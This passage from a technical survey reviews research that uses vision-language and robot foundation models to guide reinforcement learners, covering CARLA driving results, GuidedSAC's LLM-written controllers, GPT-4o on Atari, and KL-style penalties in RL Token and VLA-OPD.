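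The score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. For the car's current speed and route, CLIP compares the bird's-eye image with captions for 30 combinations of steering and speed control. The raw score is the probability of the caption for the learner's action minus the highest probability for any clearly different action, with negative results set to zero. Found-RL rescales this score to between −1 and 1 and adds a multiple of it to the reward. CLIP is fast enough to score almost every transition. But the bonus isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

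### Driving results

Qu and colleagues added guidance to SAC and to DrQ-v2, an off-policy method that trains on randomly altered copies of its input images. They ran each learner three times in the CARLA driving simulator. The table shows how the policies performed after training on the CARLA Leaderboard tasks. The driving score is the fraction of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction.

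| Driver | Driving score | Success (%) | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language teacher alone | 0.63 | 49 | 0.19 |
| TD3 | 0.53 | 37 | 0.21 |
| SAC | 0.21 | 3 | 0.50 |
| SAC with AWAG | 0.28 | 8 | 0.63 |
| SAC with VMR | 0.53 | 31 | 0.20 |
| DrQ-v2 | 0.56 | 38 | 0.19 |
| DrQ-v2 with AWAG | 0.61 | 46 | 0.13 |
| DrQ-v2 with VMR | 0.72 | 60 | 0.16 |
| DrQ-v2 with CLIP score | 0.77 | 57 | 0.14 |

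VMR raised SAC's driving score from 0.21 to 0.53 and cut its collisions from 0.50 to 0.20 per kilometre. AWAG helped SAC much less and did not reduce its collisions. The comparison isn't quite even, because VMR's weight faded while AWAG's stayed constant for SAC. When the researchers relaxed AWAG's weight early in training, the SAC policy collapsed.

TD3, which has no entropy bonus, scored 0.53 without a teacher. On these tasks, switching from SAC to another standard algorithm was therefore as effective as adding VMR, although TD3's scores varied widely between runs. The evidence that VMR helped SAC is stronger on a second benchmark, NoCrash. In the training town, SAC scored 0.24 alone and 0.71 with VMR, while TD3 scored 0.45. In a new town, SAC scored 0.24 alone and 0.61 with VMR, while TD3 scored 0.39.

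VMR did not improve DrQ-v2's scores on NoCrash, where DrQ-v2 already drove well without it. The score fell slightly in the training town, from 0.73 to 0.70, and from 0.73 to 0.64 in the new town. Collisions in the new town rose from 1.27 to 1.51 per kilometre, though the counts varied between runs by more than this difference.

All these collision counts come from tests after training, and the paper does not report collisions during training. The researchers also turned off the physics of fixed objects that were missing from the bird's-eye images, such as poles and fences, so the cars could not hit them. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the final policy's skill in traffic than about safe exploration.

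### Does the teacher's general knowledge matter?

Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model on 1.37 million recorded transitions before using it as a teacher. A third of the transitions came from Roach, a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the rest came from CARLA's autopilot, so the teacher partly imitates two existing drivers.

A small network could have learned to imitate the same drivers. It would have run hundreds of times faster and could have output a distribution for a KL penalty. The experiments don't use such a network as the teacher, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on the vision-language model's pretraining.

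Some indirect evidence suggests that pretraining helped. A behavioural clone scored 0.36 on the Leaderboard tasks, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.63. But the two also differ in size and training, so pretraining may not be the reason. Size alone doesn't explain the scores, since a fine-tuned vision-language model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.85 and another with 7 billion scored 0.76.

The recordings leave out a short period before each collision. This keeps the teacher from imitating the mistakes that led to crashes, but it also gives the teacher fewer examples of how to respond in dangerous situations, so its advice may be least reliable there.

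### A model that writes the controller

A model that writes a controller as computer code doesn't have to answer at every step. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, developed this idea in a method called GuidedSAC. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, the advisor, reviews states and images from the learner's recent trajectory and decides whether it needs help.
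2. If it does, the advisor describes what to improve, and a second model, the coder, writes a rule-based controller.
3. At each step, the controller turns the current state into a correction Δa. The system executes a + Δa, where a is SAC's own action, and stores the sum in the replay buffer.
4. After 1,000 steps, the advisor reviews the learner again.

The first continuous test was MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The learner gets a reward for reaching the top and a small penalty for using the engine. SAC stopped moving the car to avoid the penalty. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it first succeeded after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC received help from step 50,000 to 53,000 and earned high rewards almost at once. The coder's controller made the car rock back and forth, and the learner kept doing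 so after the help ended. Because reviews took place every 1,000 steps, the help required about three rounds of advice instead of 3,000 separate requests.

In the second test, a simulated humanoid with 17 joints learned to walk, and the advisor gave guidance between steps 700,000 and 800,000. GuidedSAC's reward then rose sharply and passed both competing methods' rewards. It learned a coordinated run, while SAC often learned to balance on one leg and take tiny hops. But a person had instructed the advisor to make sure that both legs moved in a sinusoidal pattern before suggesting anything else. That instruction supplied a key part of the solution, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found it unaided.

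In further MountainCar tests, Ma and colleagues set the timing of the advisor's help by hand instead of leaving it to the advisor. Earlier help worked better, and a moderate period of help worked best. If the period was too short, ordinary experience soon outnumbered the guided steps in the replay buffer, as with seeded demonstrations. Help that lasted too long kept the learner from finding better actions. Even in the main experiments, the advisor could step in only during a period the researchers chose, so those experiments are a limited test of whether it can recognise when a learner needs help.

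A controller written in code also has less capacity than a neural network. Ma and colleagues expect it to work poorly with camera images. They also expect it to make little difference for a 29-joint robot if the coder can write useful rules for only some of the joints.

### What if the guidance is worse than the learner?

Ma and colleagues prove that GuidedSAC converges to the best policy if

V_guided(s) ≥ V_learner(s) in every state s,

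where V_guided is the value of the mixture of guided and unguided behaviour. They consider this reasonable because the advisor can always choose not to intervene once the learner is good enough.

To guarantee this, the advisor would need the value of both policies in every state. In practice, it reviews one recent stretch of experience and makes a single decision for the next 1,000 steps. A correction that helps on most of the route may be harmful in a few states.

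Another problem is that a correction added to the learner's action can become dangerous as the learner improves. Suppose the best insulin dose is 5 units and the learner gives 2. The coder writes a rule that adds 3 units, so the patient receives the right dose. The buffer stores the total, and SAC learns that 5 units is a good dose. Once the learner proposes 5 units itself, the same rule raises the dose to 8.

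The humanoid experiment may also violate the assumption. According to the paper, the robot struggled to balance early in training even with guidance, and its reward rose more slowly than SAC's. But the training plot marks guidance only from step 700,000, so the slow start may have had another cause.

The practical algorithm may not need the assumption to converge. The theorem's critic evaluates the guided mixture, but the critic in the code samples the next action from the learner alone, as in ordinary SAC. With a small, finite set of states and actions, such a critic can learn from good or bad guidance as long as the data keep covering every action. Bad guidance would then delay learning and cause failures during training without changing the final policy.

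### Knowing what to do and doing it

A written controller is useful partly because a model that can describe the right strategy can still control a system badly. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues call this the "knowing–doing gap" in *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025). They asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 vision-language model, to play seven Atari games with sparse rewards. For each move, it received four recent frames and a list of the available actions.

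GPT-4o did well when the strategy was simple and timing mattered little. In Freeway, where a character has to cross a busy road, it scored 21 points. People average 29.6, and Rainbow, a reinforcement learner, scored 8 after 250,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o identified a key as the goal but could not time its movements and scored zero. In Pitfall, it recognised that it had to jump over a pit but kept failing and scored −158. In Venture, it did not recognise its own character.

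Sasso and colleagues then let GPT-4o choose a PPO learner's actions for short periods at random times. They tested this on Freeway because the model's strategy there was correct and the controls were easy. Over 100,000 steps, the guided learner improved significantly faster than PPO alone or PPO with an exploration bonus. The researchers describe this as a best case and expect much smaller gains where the advice is less reliable.

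GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The way it failed is still relevant, because recognising a goal and controlling movements precisely are different skills, and a system can get them from different models. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) combined a vision-language model with a vision-language-action model that could already move a robot arm.

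The vision-language model processes videos of the robot's attempts and rewrites the instruction. In one simulated task, the instruction "close the microwave" made the arm pick up a nearby mug, and the policy never succeeded. With "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the policy sometimes closed the door, without any change to its weights. PPO could then reinforce those successes.

When the teacher almost never takes the right action, rewriting the instruction can bring a first success sooner. A new instruction changes the teacher's probabilities across the whole episode, which is hard to do by adding noise to single actions. The robot practises with the original instruction more often as it gets better at following it. On three tasks with a real robot, the method tripled the average success rate in under an hour. It doesn't penalise departures from the original policy.

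### Staying close to a robot model

Vision-language-action models are a more natural action prior than chat models, because they are already trained to output robot movements. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, used one as the teacher for a small off-policy learner on real robots. Before the learner started, they fine-tuned the large model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task and froze it. The large model then provides a compressed description of the scene, which gives the method its name, and a proposed sequence of actions ã. The actor receives both and minimises

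−Q(s, a) + β‖a − ã‖².

Xu and colleagues describe this penalty as similar in spirit to KL regularisation, and the link can be made exact. Their actor outputs a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ. The KL divergence between this distribution and a normal distribution centred on ã with the same σ is the squared distance between the actor's mean and ã, divided by 2σ². Apart from a constant, the penalty is therefore a KL penalty with α = 2σ²β. But σ is a setting of the learner and does not reflect the large model's uncertainty, so the penalty doesn't weaken when the model's advice is unreliable.

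The robot needs 50 actions per second, and the large model can't run that often. The learner therefore outputs ten actions at a time, so it needs a new proposal from the large model only five times a second. The critic also has to pass a sparse reward back through only a tenth as many decisions. In these tests, HIL-SERL, which picks one action at a time and worked well on other robot tasks, failed to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable.

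After 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, the learner had improved on its teacher. For the critical part of installing a screw, success rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, the teacher was already reliable, but the learner was faster. Half of its insertions were quicker than every human demonstration, partly because it had learned to wiggle the connector under pressure, which helped it slide in.

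On the Ethernet task, removing the penalty reduced performance more than any other change the researchers tested. This is good evidence that staying close to a vision-language-action model can help a real robot learn from a sparse reward. But as with Found-RL, the teacher had trained on demonstrations of the task, so the benefit doesn't come from general knowledge alone.

Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-OPD*, used the KL divergence itself. A student model acts in simulation, and a stronger teacher model gives its action probabilities in every state the student reaches. The student's reward at each step is

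−(log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s)),

whose average is −KL(π‖π₀). There is no reward for completing the task. The student therefore gets its best possible score by copying the teacher exactly, and has no incentive to surpass it. The method is useful for passing on skills to a new model, but someone must first train a good teacher, for instance by reinforcement learning.

Zhong and colleagues found that the reverse KL gave higher and steadier success than the forward KL, which made the student too random, or copying only the teacher's most likely action, which made the student lose variety too early. They argue that the reverse KL filters out the teacher's uncertainty in unfamiliar states. That can't be the whole explanation, because both KL directions are minimized when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its uncertainty. The difference probably comes from how the student learns before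 it reaches that point, or from limits on what it can represent.

There is less evidence about failures during training than about final skill, but *RL Token* includes one relevant comparison. Without the large model's proposed actions as input, the actor eventually performed as well on the Ethernet task, but it failed significantly more often during training. The penalty toward those actions was still in place, so in this test, receiving them as input reduced failures beyond what the penalty achieved. But a failure here meant that the cable wasn't plugged in, not that anything broke, and a person could take over during training.

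A 2025 review, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, found that most work combining these models with reinforcement learning was still limited to simulation or simplified real-world setups, partly because of unsafe exploration.
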